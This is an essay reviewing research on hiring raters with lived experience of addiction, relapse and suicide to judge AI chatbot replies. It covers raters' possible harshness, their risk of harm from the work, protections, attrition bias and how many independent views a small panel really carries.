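A rater who correctly recognises a person's shame may still have little sympathy for them. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) found in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* that people who had come through a distressing event judged someone who failed to endure a similar one more harshly than did people who had never faced it or were still going through it. If this holds for addiction, raters in long recovery may be less inclined than others to give a high rating to a kind reply to someone who has just relapsed.

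### Judging someone who gives up

The first of the five studies took place at a polar plunge, an event where people enter icy water. The researchers randomly assigned 54 participants to answer questions either in the heated waiting room beforehand or within a week afterwards. They all read about Pat, who badly wants to do the plunge but can't bear the cold while waiting and goes home. On scales from 1 to 7, people who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat than those still waiting (3.54 against 4.60) and more contempt (2.98 against 1.90). These differences, of 0.65 and 0.79 standard deviations, are the largest in the paper. But the people in the waiting room were about to enter the water, and being nervous may have made them kinder.

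The plungers might have been harsher only because they had learned that the water is bearable. The second study tested this explanation with a 20-minute test of memorising nine-digit numbers. Three groups of students judged an employee who had become too tired to finish the same test. One group did so while still tired from taking it, another a week after taking it, and the third without ever taking it. If knowing the test made people harsh, the first two groups should have been equally harsh, but the students who were still tired were the kindest of the three groups.

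The third study was about unemployment. Its 227 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, either were looking for work, had done so in the past, or had never been out of a job. They read about a man who gives up on finding work after many rejections and starts selling drugs.

| Judgment | Never went through it | Came through it | Still going through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test: employee's competence (0–100) | 47.4 | 41.9 | 54.3 |
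| Memory test: willingness to rehire (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.36 | 4.98 |
| Unemployment: compassion (1–7) | 4.78 | 4.36 | 5.15 |
| Unemployment: overall opinion of the man (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.87 | 4.56 |

Ruttan and colleagues compared people who had come through an ordeal with the other two groups combined, and found differences of 0.41 to 0.46 standard deviations. A developer choosing between raters with and without a history needs the comparison with people who had no history (the first column) alone. Those differences are about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and by my rough calculation from the published figures, none of the four is statistically significant. They all point the same way, so the effect is probably real. But the clearest result in these two studies is that people still going through an ordeal are kinder than people who have come through it.

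### Why it looks easier afterwards

The proposed explanation is based on the hot–cold empathy gap. People who have come through an ordeal can't recall how hard it felt, but they do remember that they managed it. The ordeal therefore looks easier to overcome, and someone who fails seems more to blame. In the unemployment study, people who had found work again rated unemployment as less difficult to overcome (4.60 out of 7) than those who had never been unemployed (5.01) or still were (5.48). Lower perceived difficulty statistically explained some of their lower compassion, though the confidence interval (0.006 to 0.196) only just excluded zero.

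The study didn't measure how well people remembered their distress, so it can't separate forgetting from pride in having coped. The explanation also doesn't require experienced people to be wrong. Ruttan and colleagues note that someone who has done the plunge before may be right to tell novices that they can manage it.

### Failing and coping

The fourth study tested whether the harshness applies only to failure. Its 323 participants said whether anyone had bullied or teased them, then read one of three stories about a high school student. In the first, a bullied student loses control and injures several people. In the second, he is hurt but keeps enduring the bullying. In the third, he commits the same violence out of grief over a sibling's death. The table gives average compassion on the seven-point scale.

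| Student in the story | Participants with a history of bullying | Participants without one |
|---|---|---|
| Turns violent after bullying | 4.89 | 5.43 |
| Endures the bullying | 5.98 | 5.68 |
| Turns violent out of grief | 4.15 | 4.05 |

Participants who had been bullied felt less compassion than other participants for the student who failed to endure bullying. They felt somewhat more compassion for the student who endured it, though this difference was not significant (p = .099), and they had a significantly better overall opinion of him (p = .027). Having been bullied made no difference to how participants reacted to the grief story, so it had not simply made them less tolerant of violence or of people who lose control.

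The gap in the first row is 0.44 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a lot. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one without a history of bullying would be more compassionate about 62% of the time. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so "harsher" here means less sympathetic rather than hostile.

*I (Don't) Feel Your Pain* (2022), a Kellogg Insight newsletter from Nordgren's business school, says that people who have endured a hardship are less likely to show compassion for someone enduring the same one. This omits the condition that the person is failing to cope, and the fourth study suggests the opposite for someone who is coping.

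Few people expect the effect. In the fifth study, 112 people read the story of the bullied student who turns violent and chose which of two teachers he should approach for a lighter punishment. One teacher had overcome bullying as a teenager and the other had no experience of it. Ninety-nine chose the teacher who had overcome it, including 42 of the 45 participants who had been bullied. A developer who recruits on intuition would probably make the same choice. Raters in recovery might also sincerely describe themselves as lenient, so asking them would not establish whether they are.

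### Which reply a rater in long recovery might favour

The message from the woman who drank after eleven months sober describes both coping and failing, so a rater may be kind or harsh depending on whether they think mainly of the eleven months or of tonight. If the effect holds, a rater with ten years of sobriety might read "the eleven months still count" as an excuse and choose the list because it sends her to a meeting. The same rater might rank a third reply above both if it told her to stop feeling sorry for herself and start again from day one. The recorded choice would not show whether the rater had thought about her safety or had lost patience with her. Impatience might even lead the rater to the right choice for a heavy drinker who needs the clinic.

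The studies measured participants' feelings about a person, though, and no participant chose a reply. Someone with little sympathy for the woman could still know that a cold answer would make her close the chat. Peer supporters are especially likely to know this because they have seen how people respond.

Many people in long recovery have relapsed, and Ruttan and colleagues tested few people like them. Every student finished the memory test, and only 46 participants in the bullying study had fought back when they were bullied. Those 46 were marginally more compassionate towards the violent student. A rater who relapsed four times before getting sober may therefore be gentler than one who stopped at the first attempt. Ruttan and colleagues also suggest the opposite could happen, because people may come to remember handling their own struggles better than they did.

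### Current, recent and distant experience

A developer who records only that a rater "has experience of addiction" would put the kindest and harshest groups in these studies into one category. It makes more sense to separate current experience from recent experience, which ended weeks or months ago, and distant experience, which ended years ago. The drug users who saw more stigma in the study by Giorgi and colleagues had current or very recent experience, so their labels are weak evidence of how people in long recovery would judge the same material.

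Harshness may not take years to develop, since a week or less was enough in the plunge and memory-test studies. Ruttan and colleagues also found that how long ago formerly unemployed people had been out of work was not significantly related to their compassion. But recovery from addiction has no clear end, as a test does. Someone three weeks sober still has cravings and may be more like people who are still going through addiction, so research on addiction itself has to establish when the experience stops being recent.

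Hiring through peer-support organisations would mostly bring in people whose own experience is years behind them. According to *Bridge Over Troubled Waters?* (2025), certified recovery specialists in the United States must attest to their own recovery, and the minimum time in recovery varies by state. In *Enhancing Role Integrity for Peer Workers*, participants had been in recovery for an average of about 6.3 years.

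Screening for people "in recovery" would also miss those who overcame a problem but never thought of themselves that way. *A UK national study of prevalence and correlates* included 379 of them in its sample of people who had overcome a drug or alcohol problem. A common explanation was that they had simply decided to stop and done so. On Ruttan's account, these people could be among the harshest judges, since stopping seems to have been easy for them.

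### Evidence that hardship makes people kinder

There appears to be no independent direct replication of the 2015 studies, and much of the wider research links hardship to greater compassion. *Epidemiology of compassion* (2022), a literature review, found that 9 of 13 tests linked past adversity to greater compassion. In *Guilt Underlies Compassion Among Those Who Have Suffered Adversity*, Lim and DeSteno (2023) offer guilt as one reason, based on three studies with 350 people. These findings don't contradict Ruttan's results if the people needing compassion were victims of misfortune, as in the review's examples of disasters and violence between groups. If so, it matters a great deal whether raters see a relapse as misfortune or as failure, and two people in recovery may well disagree about that.

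In *Assessment of Tobacco-Related Approach and Attentional Biases*, ex-smokers viewed smoking more negatively than smokers did but less negatively than non-smokers. On a scale where higher scores are more negative, smokers averaged 33.7, ex-smokers 38.1 and non-smokers 45.7. This goes against the stereotype that people who quit become especially intolerant of smoking, but the ex-smokers were rating the habit and might have been less forgiving about a friend who took it up again.

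*Relational Attributions for One's Own Resilience Predict Compassion for Others* (Ruttan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines why some people who have overcome a hardship are kind to those still struggling and others are not. People who said that others had helped them through were more compassionate. This held for ex-smokers and for people who had been through bereavement, divorce or bullying at work. Crediting luck or other circumstances was not linked to compassion in the same way. Most people who had overcome unemployment mainly credited themselves.

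This result could favour peer supporters and members of mutual-aid groups, who are probably more likely than most to credit a sponsor or a group for their sobriety. A developer could also screen applicants by asking how they got through and noting whether they mention other people's help. Their answers would be a better guide to their sympathy than the fact that they recovered, although nobody has tried this with raters.

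### Counsellors and coaches who have been addicted

Addiction treatment has employed people in recovery for decades, so if they had a strong tendency to judge clients harshly, it should have shown up there. *Substance Abuse Counselors With and Without a Personal History of Clinical Dependency* (Culbreth, 2000) reviewed 16 reports and found no apparent difference in treatment outcomes between counsellors in recovery and others, and clients did not see either group as more effective. But the two groups used different methods and saw addiction differently, and a rater's view of addiction could affect which reply they choose even if it doesn't affect the outcome of a year of treatment.

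In *Counselor prejudice, history of recovery, and client race/gender* (Roach, 2005), 120 addiction counsellors each read a description of a substance-dependent client. Their own recovery status was unrelated to their views on what had caused the client's problems or how well the client was functioning, but racial and gender prejudice was related to how far they held the client responsible. The study is evidence against the idea that counsellors in recovery are generally harsher. However, it varied the client's race and gender, not whether the client was coping or had relapsed, so it did not test the condition that mattered in the bullying study.

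Counsellors in recovery tend to describe themselves as more patient. In *Substance Abuse Counselors' Recovery Status and Self-Schemas*, Nielson (2016) interviewed 12 counsellors, half of them in recovery. One said that colleagues without a history of addiction could get tired of a client and think "there he goes again". Another said she didn't take it personally when clients got into trouble. These accounts are weak evidence, because nearly everyone in Ruttan's fifth study expected experience to make people lenient.

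The counsellors in recovery also tended to see addiction as permanent. One said, "Once a pickle, never a cucumber." Counsellors without that history saw it as one kind of ordinary human suffering. Those who see addiction as permanent might find a relapse less surprising and so more forgivable, or they might see a single drink as more serious, despite the woman's eleven months of sobriety. Nielson cites earlier research in which counsellors in recovery were more likely than others to diagnose alcoholism from the same information, and other research in which they used a wider range of techniques and goals.

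The way peer workers treat one another offers more direct evidence of harshness. *Workforce outcomes among substance use peer supports* (2025), a review, reports that peer workers who returned to uncontrolled use faced shame and ostracism, even from fellow peers. This is close to the relapse example, but a colleague's relapse, unlike a stranger's message, also threatens the service and perhaps the other workers' own sobriety.

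People in recovery can also be harsh about how someone else recovers. Methadone and buprenorphine reduce the risk of death from opioid addiction, but some people who recovered through abstinence don't regard those who take them as sober. *A Better Life* found that judgment from 12-step mutual-aid groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous was a major reason people had avoided medication or considered giving it up. *Recovery housing and on-the-ground research priorities* (2025) describes a study of 90 residents of shared recovery houses in which those not on medication viewed it negatively. A rater with that view might mark down a reply that recommends medication, even when it is the treatment most likely to keep the user alive.

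### Whether training helps

*The development of a recovery coaching training curriculum* (Moffitt, Fallin-Bennett et al., 2024) describes a Kentucky programme meant to change such views. It gave recovery coaches, all with a history of addiction, about 150 hours of training, including role plays and a final test on explaining medication. Ninety-three coaches and 16 supervisors completed it. The researchers interviewed three coaches, and the two from a 12-step background said the training had challenged their views on abstinence and medication. One had thought of much harm reduction, such as teaching safer injection, as "enabling" until a trainer asked whether they wanted people who were still using to die.

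The account shows how a change of mind can happen, but not how often. Supervisors had nominated the coaches for interview, and nobody measured attitudes before and after the training. The training also focused more on medication and harm reduction than on sympathy for people who relapse. Guenzel and Dai (2021), in *Addiction peer recovery coach training pilot*, compared trainees before and after a course, but there were only 12 trainees and the questions were about their confidence. Guenzel and Dai found no earlier research on the effects of training recovery coaches.

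Raters who can set their attitudes aside may not need to change them. *Survey of Massachusetts peer recovery coaches' attitudes toward the use of psychedelics* (2024) found that coaches worried about the harms of psychedelic treatment for addiction, but most said they would be comfortable coaching somebody who was receiving it. A rater might likewise approve of a reply that supports a route to recovery they would never have taken themselves.

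Meeting many different people might also soften judgment, but there is little evidence for this. *Attitudes towards people who use substances* surveyed 71 mental health clinicians at a Canadian hospital and found no significant association between years of clinical experience and attitudes to substance use. Clinicians with postgraduate education had more positive attitudes towards relapse risk than those with diplomas, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the survey was not about people in recovery.

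Ruttan and colleagues proposed remedies but did not test them. A counsellor who overcame addiction could think about other patients who are struggling, or about how many people relapse. People could also write down their views during an ordeal and consult them once it is over. The AXLE interview, by contrast, asks for memories only afterwards. In Kellogg Insight, Nordgren advises asking how upset the other person seems, not how upset you remember being. This is harder when the other person has written only two lines.

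The most researched remedy is to encourage people to credit those who helped them. The 2024 experiments tested this with ex-smokers, people with advanced degrees and people who had finished a tiring task. The results were mixed, according to the Rotman School of Management, where two of the researchers work. People who got through without help may have nobody to credit.

A developer could test for harshness by adapting the bullying study. Raters with current, recent, distant and no experience of addiction would choose a warm or a stern reply to each of two versions of a message. In one version the woman has drunk, and in the other she badly wants to but hasn't. If Ruttan's account is right, raters with distant experience should choose the stern reply more often than raters with none, but only when she has drunk. If they choose it more often for both versions, they may just prefer directness,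 and the developer would need to ask recipients whether they also prefer it.

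## Does the work harm the raters?

The strongest objection to this work is that developers recruit people because they have relapsed or been suicidal, then expose them to more suffering by paying them to read about relapse and suicide, perhaps for hours a day. Many will need the money, which gives a rater who is struggling a reason to hide it and carry on. If raters become ill, the developer still has their labels, but those working as contractors may have no sick pay or health cover.

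The objection is that the work could harm raters in four ways. They could develop secondary traumatic stress. Their own illness or craving could return. An employer or platform could learn of a diagnosis or drug use and hold it against them. Drawing on the same painful memories every day could wear them down. There appear to be no studies of raters whom a developer hired for their lived experience, so the evidence comes from similar jobs.

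### Moderators and data workers

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 content moderators, who decide which posts a platform should remove. The moderators were recruited through contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines, and spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. On questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above the threshold for depression.

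The researchers also studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area and compared them with 26 data labellers and technical support workers, whose jobs were not expected to involve distressing material. Trained clinical interviewers assessed both groups.

| Measure | Moderators | Data labellers and support workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5.3% | 0% |
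| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The interviews found one case of PTSD among the 19 moderators, while the questionnaires had found five. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely as comparison workers to have a current mood disorder, but that figure comes from three cases among the moderators and none among the comparison workers. Interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe. However, they scored symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and only one comparison worker had one, so that group's average was bound to be close to zero.

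Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job. Moderation may have caused their past depression, or people who had been depressed may have been more likely to become moderators. In the second case, these companies already unintentionally employ many people with lived experience of depression. The heavier drinking among labellers and support workers suggests that ordinary data work may not be safe for someone in recovery either, though the difference had disappeared three months later.

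Hours of exposure per day did not predict symptoms in either sample. Most of these moderators saw distressing material for about four hours a day or less, so the result doesn't show that a full day of it would be safe. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, did find a link between frequency of exposure and symptoms among 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. Those who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and had more symptoms of secondary trauma. But the moderators reported how often they saw content they themselves found distressing, so a person who is more easily upset would report more exposure to the same posts.

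Moderators often see images of abuse, whereas raters mostly read text, but text can be upsetting too. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), annotators labelled toxic language and regularly answered questions about their wellbeing. At some point, 62% said that the task affected them more negatively than similar work without such language, including 30% who said "much more". These figures use each person's most negative answer, so they don't show how people usually felt.

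### Whether a painful history adds to the risk

The best evidence on personal history comes from studies of therapists and others who treat trauma victims. *Meta-analysis of risk factors for secondary traumatic stress in therapeutic work* (Hensel et al., 2015) pooled 38 studies and found a correlation of 0.19 between having a trauma history and symptoms of this stress. This is a small effect. If half of a workforce had a trauma history, a randomly chosen person with one would have worse symptoms than a randomly chosen person without one about 61% of the time.

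The share of a therapist's caseload that involved trauma had the same correlation with symptoms, 0.19. Therapists with more support at work (−0.17) or from friends and family (−0.26) tended to have fewer symptoms. A developer can change how much of a rater's work concerns crises and how much support the rater gets, and these seem to matter about as much as the rater's past, which it can't change.

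Hiring clinicians instead would not avoid the problem. Henderson, Jewell and colleagues (2024), in *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals*, reviewed studies in which between 19% and 81% of professionals had a trauma history. Fourteen of the 18 studies that tested the link found significantly more secondary traumatic stress among those professionals. Many developers would screen for a history of mental illness, which is different from a history of trauma. *Compassion Fatigue Among Practicing and Future Psychiatrists*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, found higher compassion fatigue scores among psychiatrists with either history.

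Estimates of harm vary greatly with the measure. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors*, a review, includes one study in which 77% of volunteers had symptoms of compassion fatigue and another in which 6% had moderate or high emotional exhaustion. In *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, all the workers reported low secondary traumatic stress, and their symptoms were milder in the week after a shift than in the week before. Helping a caller may bring relief that a rater would not get.

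Moderators of online mental health forums do work that is closer to rating, because they read messages from distressed strangers. Robinson, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums*, drew on nine papers, 18 interviews and five training manuals. They concluded that lived experience can make moderators more resilient when they are well, but that posts close to their own lives can provoke painful feelings. Moderators took satisfaction in seeing users get help, and they worried when anonymity left them unsure whether someone was safe. Raters may have the same worry with less of the satisfaction, because they can't reply to the woman in the relapse example and will never find out whether she got through the night.

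### Relapse and burnout among peer workers

Paid peer supporters, or peer workers, could relapse under the strain of the job. Gillard, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of working as a peer worker in mental health services*, cite a survey of 84 American peer workers in which 44% had a mental health relapse while in the job. This is a reason for caution, but mental illness often returns whatever a person's job, and the figure has no comparison group.

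Gillard and colleagues followed 32 peer workers in England for a year. After four months in the job, their wellbeing had fallen by about half a standard deviation. At 12 months it was no longer significantly different from the start. Their emotional exhaustion then averaged 11.8, compared with 19.7 in a large sample of British nurses, and none reported a recent psychiatric admission or crisis care. However, the 12-month data covered only 21 of the 32. If some of the others dropped out because they were unwell, the results look better than they should. The job was also part-time, averaging 18 hours a week, and the workers had a team and an experienced peer worker as supervisor.

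Other peer workers have had mixed experiences. *Workplace experiences of mental health consumer peer workers in New South Wales* (Scanlan, Still and colleagues, 2020) found that 67 peer workers were no more burnt out than other mental health staff. In addiction services, the review *Workforce outcomes among substance use peer supports* reports that roughly one- to two-thirds of surveyed peer workers were exhausted enough to indicate burnout. Full-time workers were more exhausted. Yet some peer workers in the review said that the job strengthened their recovery by giving them purpose and social support.

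The relationships that make peer work rewarding can also make it painful. *Peer supporters' mental health and emotional wellbeing needs* describes supporters who were distressed when people they had grown close to relapsed, and whose own traumas came back when they heard others' accounts. Raters don't form these relationships, but the accounts they read may still bring back their own traumas. These studies contain little about craving, which a vivid description of a drink might set off in someone newly sober.

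### Sixteen messages or seven thousand

Research on suicide gives more reassuring results. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies that exposed participants to questions or other content about suicide. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. According to *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*, a summary on the research blog The Mental Elf, the studies had 13,192 participants, and those at high risk did no worse than the rest.

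The fall in suicidal thoughts appeared only in studies that compared the same people before and after. Studies with a control group found no effect on suicidal thoughts. People who are distressed when a study begins often feel better later anyway, so the evidence for a lack of harm is stronger than the evidence for a benefit. An average could also hide harm to a few people.

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, a review, describes a controlled trial of 266 adults who had recently been suicidal. Those who read an article by somebody with lived experience had a slightly lower suicide risk than those who read a control article, and the difference lasted at least a week. But that article was written to help its readers, whereas raters read messages from people who may still be in danger, along with some bad replies to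 them.

A research study also exposes raters to much less material than a job does. The doctors who checked SIM-VAIL's scores typically rated 16 exchanges in 22 minutes. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four temporary workers labelled potentially toxic online texts at $15 an hour, working about 20 hours a week for eight weeks, or about 160 hours each. At the doctors' pace, a rater would get through about 7,000 exchanges in that time. If one exchange in a thousand closely resembled a rater's own worst experience, the chance of meeting at least one would be under 2% in a session of 16 and over 99% in 7,000.

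Research participation and labelling differ in more than frequency. A research participant can usually stop without losing much, but a worker who stops may miss the rent. Participants also talk about themselves, sometimes to an interviewer who listens, and interviews reduced distress in the pooled studies while surveys did not. The studies also had ethical approval and probably had safeguards in place. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* cautions that most laboratory procedures in suicide research have been of low to moderate intensity. The meta-analysis is good evidence that a developer can safely ask applicants about suicide, but weak evidence about the effects of months of labelling.

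### Disclosure and repeated use of one's own story

Recruiting for lived experience means asking people to reveal it. A crowd worker who admits to illegal drug use in a screening question may not know who will store the answer, and an AXLE interview would leave a much fuller record. Openness can also be a relief. One of Gillard's peer workers felt empowered and confident in the role, unlike in a previous job where the employer knew nothing about their mental health. But the same person avoided explaining the job to friends, in case they asked about a diagnosis.

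Fear of exposure may also make it harder to get help. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who worried about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service had more distress and secondary trauma. The survey can't show whether the worry came first, since people in worse health have more to keep private.

Raters may also have to keep their work confidential. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) note in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that many moderators sign non-disclosure agreements, and that companies encourage or require some people who test AI systems to keep their findings confidential. Among the international moderators in Gauthier's study, those who had told fewer people about their work had more symptoms of depression, though this may partly reflect having fewer friends. Still, a rater in recovery could have to tell a company about their addiction but be forbidden to tell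 their sponsor about a message that upset them.

There is less evidence on the strain of using the same memories repeatedly. One peer worker told Gillard and colleagues that clinicians don't appreciate "how difficult it is to use your lived experience on a daily basis". Over the year, the group also became slightly more detached from the people they supported, though less so than the nurses. Robinson and colleagues warn that forum moderators can become desensitised too. Detachment might protect a rater, but it would weaken the reaction the developer was paying for.

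### The case against keeping people out

Excluding people with a history of distress would harm them too, by denying them paid work over a health risk factor that predicts little about any individual. Adults with such histories already work as nurses and counsellors, and they can weigh the risks of rating for themselves. Scanlan and colleagues describe the belief that peer workers are too fragile for the job as part of the stigma these workers face. Professionals can also be too cautious. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey in which 65% of ethics committee members feared that suicide research might increase participants' risk, despite the evidence that talking about suicide often reduces distress.

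The work can also benefit raters. For one of Gillard's peer workers it was the first paid job in about eight years, and others said it gave their suffering a use. They also valued meeting people, learning from colleagues and having a proper contract. Someone who labels messages alone at home, paid by the item, would get few of these benefits. Their consent would also mean less if they needed the money and didn't know what they were going to read. The case for this work is therefore strongest when the job offers decent conditions, clear information and a real option to stop.

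### Protections

Raters can choose topics sensibly only if they know what to expect. Robinson and colleagues recommend warning forum moderators about distressing content before they start, so that they can decide whether to do the work and how much. A developer could show applicants a few sample messages and let them rule out particular subjects. Someone whose brother died of an overdose might be happy to rate conversations about panic attacks but not about drug use. This advice comes from interviews and manuals. *Locating Risk* (2025) points out that researchers have done little work on how disturbing content affects such workers, so it is hard to tell applicants how likely they are to be harmed.

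Limits on annotation volume are common. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends at most three hours of annotation a day, with regular breaks and meetings where annotators can raise problems, and describes such precautions as enough to protect their mental health. That claim is too confident, because the international moderators in Gauthier's study averaged three hours a day of distressing content and many had symptoms. Mixing crisis messages with ordinary ones may help in addition to shortening the day, given Hensel and colleagues' findings on the share of a caseload that involves trauma.

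In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), a DeepMind study, raters could decline to rate a conversation after reading it. Two mentioned skipping one about sexual content, and another said that one about suicide was sensitive for them. The researchers suspected that the option to skip was good for raters' wellbeing but did not test this. Some of the harm may already have happened by the time a rater has read the conversation, so showing a topic label beforehand would protect them better. Raters also need the same pay for skipped items as for completed ones, because otherwise those who most need the money will skip least.

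There is more evidence for supervision, though all of it is correlational. Peer workers in New South Wales reported better experiences when a senior peer worker supervised them, and supportive supervisors were also associated with better outcomes in the review of addiction services. The evidence for counselling services is weaker. In Spence and DeMarco's study, moderators who used them had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less distress. Developers should pay raters for time spent in supervision, because pieceworkers lose earnings when they attend unpaid meetings.

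To keep screening confidential, a developer could have a peer-run organisation do it and pass on only a code for each suitable applicant. The developer would never see a name next to a diagnosis, but it would have to trust the organisation's judgment. A relapse plan would set out whom a rater can tell, how much paid leave they can take and how they can return. In two studies in the addiction review, such procedures eased peer workers' fears of losing their jobs. It is unknown whether these procedures prevent relapses, but raters who are less afraid of dismissal have less reason to hide a relapse.

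### When distressed raters leave

The right to skip or leave protects raters, but it changes whose judgments end up in the data. In an invented example, ten raters with recent experience of addiction and ten with distant experience compare the warm reply with the list. Eight of the recent group and four of the distant group choose the warm reply.

| Who remains | Votes for the warm reply | Share |
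|---|---|---|
| All 20 raters | 12 | 60% |
| Half of those with recent experience have left | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| All of those with recent experience have left | 4 of 10 | 40% |

By the last row the list has become the preferred reply, although no rater has changed their mind. Ruttan's results make a shift in this direction plausible. People still going through an ordeal were kinder than those who had come through it, and they may also find the messages hardest to read. But Israelashvili and colleagues found that more distressed observers judged a speaker's feelings less accurately. Losing the most distressed raters might therefore make the labels more accurate but less sympathetic.

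Skipping can have a similar effect on individual items, and it is harder to notice because the rater is still on the panel. Raters are probably most likely to skip the messages closest to their own experience, which are the ones the developer hired them to label. A developer could record skips by topic and compare the earlier labels of raters who left with those of raters who stayed. If the two groups differ, the developer could recruit replacements with similar experience or give more weight to similar raters who remain, though a small panel may have none left.

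## How many people's experience does a panel carry?

A panel of raters with lived experience might have only ten members, because finding, screening and supporting people with the right history takes time. How well it represents the very large number of users in distress depends on who joins and how many labels each member gives.

### Who never joins

Recruitment reaches people who are well enough to work and willing to tell a company about their distress, addiction or crisis. It mostly misses people who are still very ill, never recovered, or distrust institutions because of how hospitals or the police treated them, and it can't reach anyone who has died.

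These gaps can bias the labels. Suppose 100 people get a stern reply after a relapse. Forty get sober and remember the reply as the push they needed, while the other sixty keep drinking or die. A panel of people in recovery could include only people from the forty, and they might all prefer the stern reply. Hiring more raters from the same source would make the developer more confident in the labels without correcting the bias.

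Asking applicants for an account of their experience could narrow the panel further. *The Recovery Narrative*, a critique of recovery stories as a genre, argues that accounts of repeated relapse and readmission are less likely to count as recovery stories, and that the people who tell them can also be left out. According to research cited in *How to Tell a Recovery Story ‘Professionally’?*, which is about training for peer support workers, an acceptable story moves "from tragedy to triumph". *Nothing's changed, baby* warns that researchers and editors may unknowingly exclude the stories of people with multiple and complex needs. A woman who has relapsed six times and is still struggling can't tell that kind of triumphant story, though she may know more about relapse than anyone on the panel.

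### The same few spokespeople

Health research has a similar problem with the patients who advise on studies. HEXI's *Patient and public involvement in research*, a University of Oxford resource, describes them as mostly white, middle class and retired, quite often with a background in health or research. Staff can add to the imbalance when they choose who takes part. In *Involvement of service user representatives on a healthcare organizational level*, a study of Norwegian health centres, professionals hand-picked former users based on their health condition, their motivation and the centre's needs.

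*Tensions in patient involvement and engagement in health research and development* (Kiani, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 29 people in Sweden, including 14 patient representatives. One representative complained of seeing "the same people spinning around all the time" and worried about becoming one of them. Interviewees expected representatives to know medical terms, research procedures and health law, but also to keep an ordinary patient's outlook. Poor health, inadequate transport and weak digital skills made it harder for others to take part. A rating panel could easily come to rely on the same few people too, since rehiring someone who knows the guidelines is cheaper than training a newcomer.

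Defenders of patient involvement reply that representatives contribute knowledge and need not be a statistical sample. *Who should I involve in my research and why?* (Staley, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel of people with mental health problems who reviewed plans for an MRI study of people with psychosis. Only the member who had experienced psychosis could explain that, if he felt paranoid, he would need to know exactly what music would play in the headphones before agreeing to take part. HEXI also considers it unrealistic to expect every small committee to reflect a whole population.

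This reply works well for advisers but less well for raters. Researchers can judge the point about the music for themselves, however unusual the person who made it. A rater's click comes without a reason and counts as one more vote in the reward model, so it matters a great deal how many people would have voted the other way.

Advisers also need experience relevant to the question. Staley and colleagues describe a group that the charity Parkinson's UK had chosen for its mix of ages, ethnicities and genders. The group strongly disliked a device for managing medicines, although patients the researcher had consulted earlier were enthusiastic. Everyone in the group had mild enough symptoms to travel to a meeting in London, and they wanted something small to carry. The device was large and better suited to housebound people.

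Organisations may question a panel's representativeness only when they dislike its advice. Knowles, Walkington and colleagues (2022), in *Contributors are representative, as long as they agree*, compared two groups that advised health researchers in north-west England. When a group with lived experience asked for changes, two researchers doubted that its members were representative. When a panel of experienced contributors supported a project, the researchers credited it in their reports with giving the patient perspective. The evidence comes from only two groups and different kinds of records, but AI developers would face the same temptation to advertise a panel's approval as the view of people with lived experience and dismiss its objections as the opinions of ten individuals.

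### What "peer supporter" means

Hiring peer supporters doesn't guarantee relevant experience. In Singapore, people may call themselves peer supporters with or without lived experience or professional credentials, according to *I'm Not Able to Be There for You* (Sim and Choo, 2026). Sim and Choo interviewed 20 trained peer supporters, 13 of whom described first-hand experience of problems such as burnout, anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts. Others came to the role through a relative's depression or a friend's suicidal crisis. Some of the remaining seven may have had such problems without mentioning them.

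Sim and Choo call these differing expectations of what a peer supporter is "definitional plurality". Their earlier paper, *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (2025), notes that Singapore has a formal certification programme alongside volunteer-run and youth-led schemes, while the United States and Australia have national programmes that make the role more formal. Lara, Bond and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 people across several countries for *Peer with a P versus a p*, and 89% said they shared lived experience as part of their work.

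If a developer hired ten supporters like those in Singapore, six or seven might have first-hand experience of some mental health problem. The paper's examples don't include addiction, so possibly none of the ten would have experienced it. Seventeen of the 20 supporters in Singapore were under 35, so few could have had decades of illness or recovery. A developer would do better to ask what each applicant has been through and when, and to separately record their experience of supporting others.

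### Why 10,000 labels can count as 25

Labels from one person tend to resemble one another. A rater who hates being given advice will mark it down in message after message. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, explain how to allow for this in medical trials, where patients of the same doctor tend to be alike. The same formula works for raters:

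effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of labels, m is the number from each rater, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two labels from the same rater. The effective number of labels equals N if ρ is 0, and equals the number of raters if ρ is 1, because each rater is then repeating one opinion.

Suppose five raters share 10,000 labels and ρ is 0.2. Each gives 2,000 labels, so the denominator is 1 + 1,999 × 0.2 = 400.8, and the effective number is about 25. With fifty raters, each gives 200 labels, the denominator falls to 40.8 and the effective number rises to about 245.

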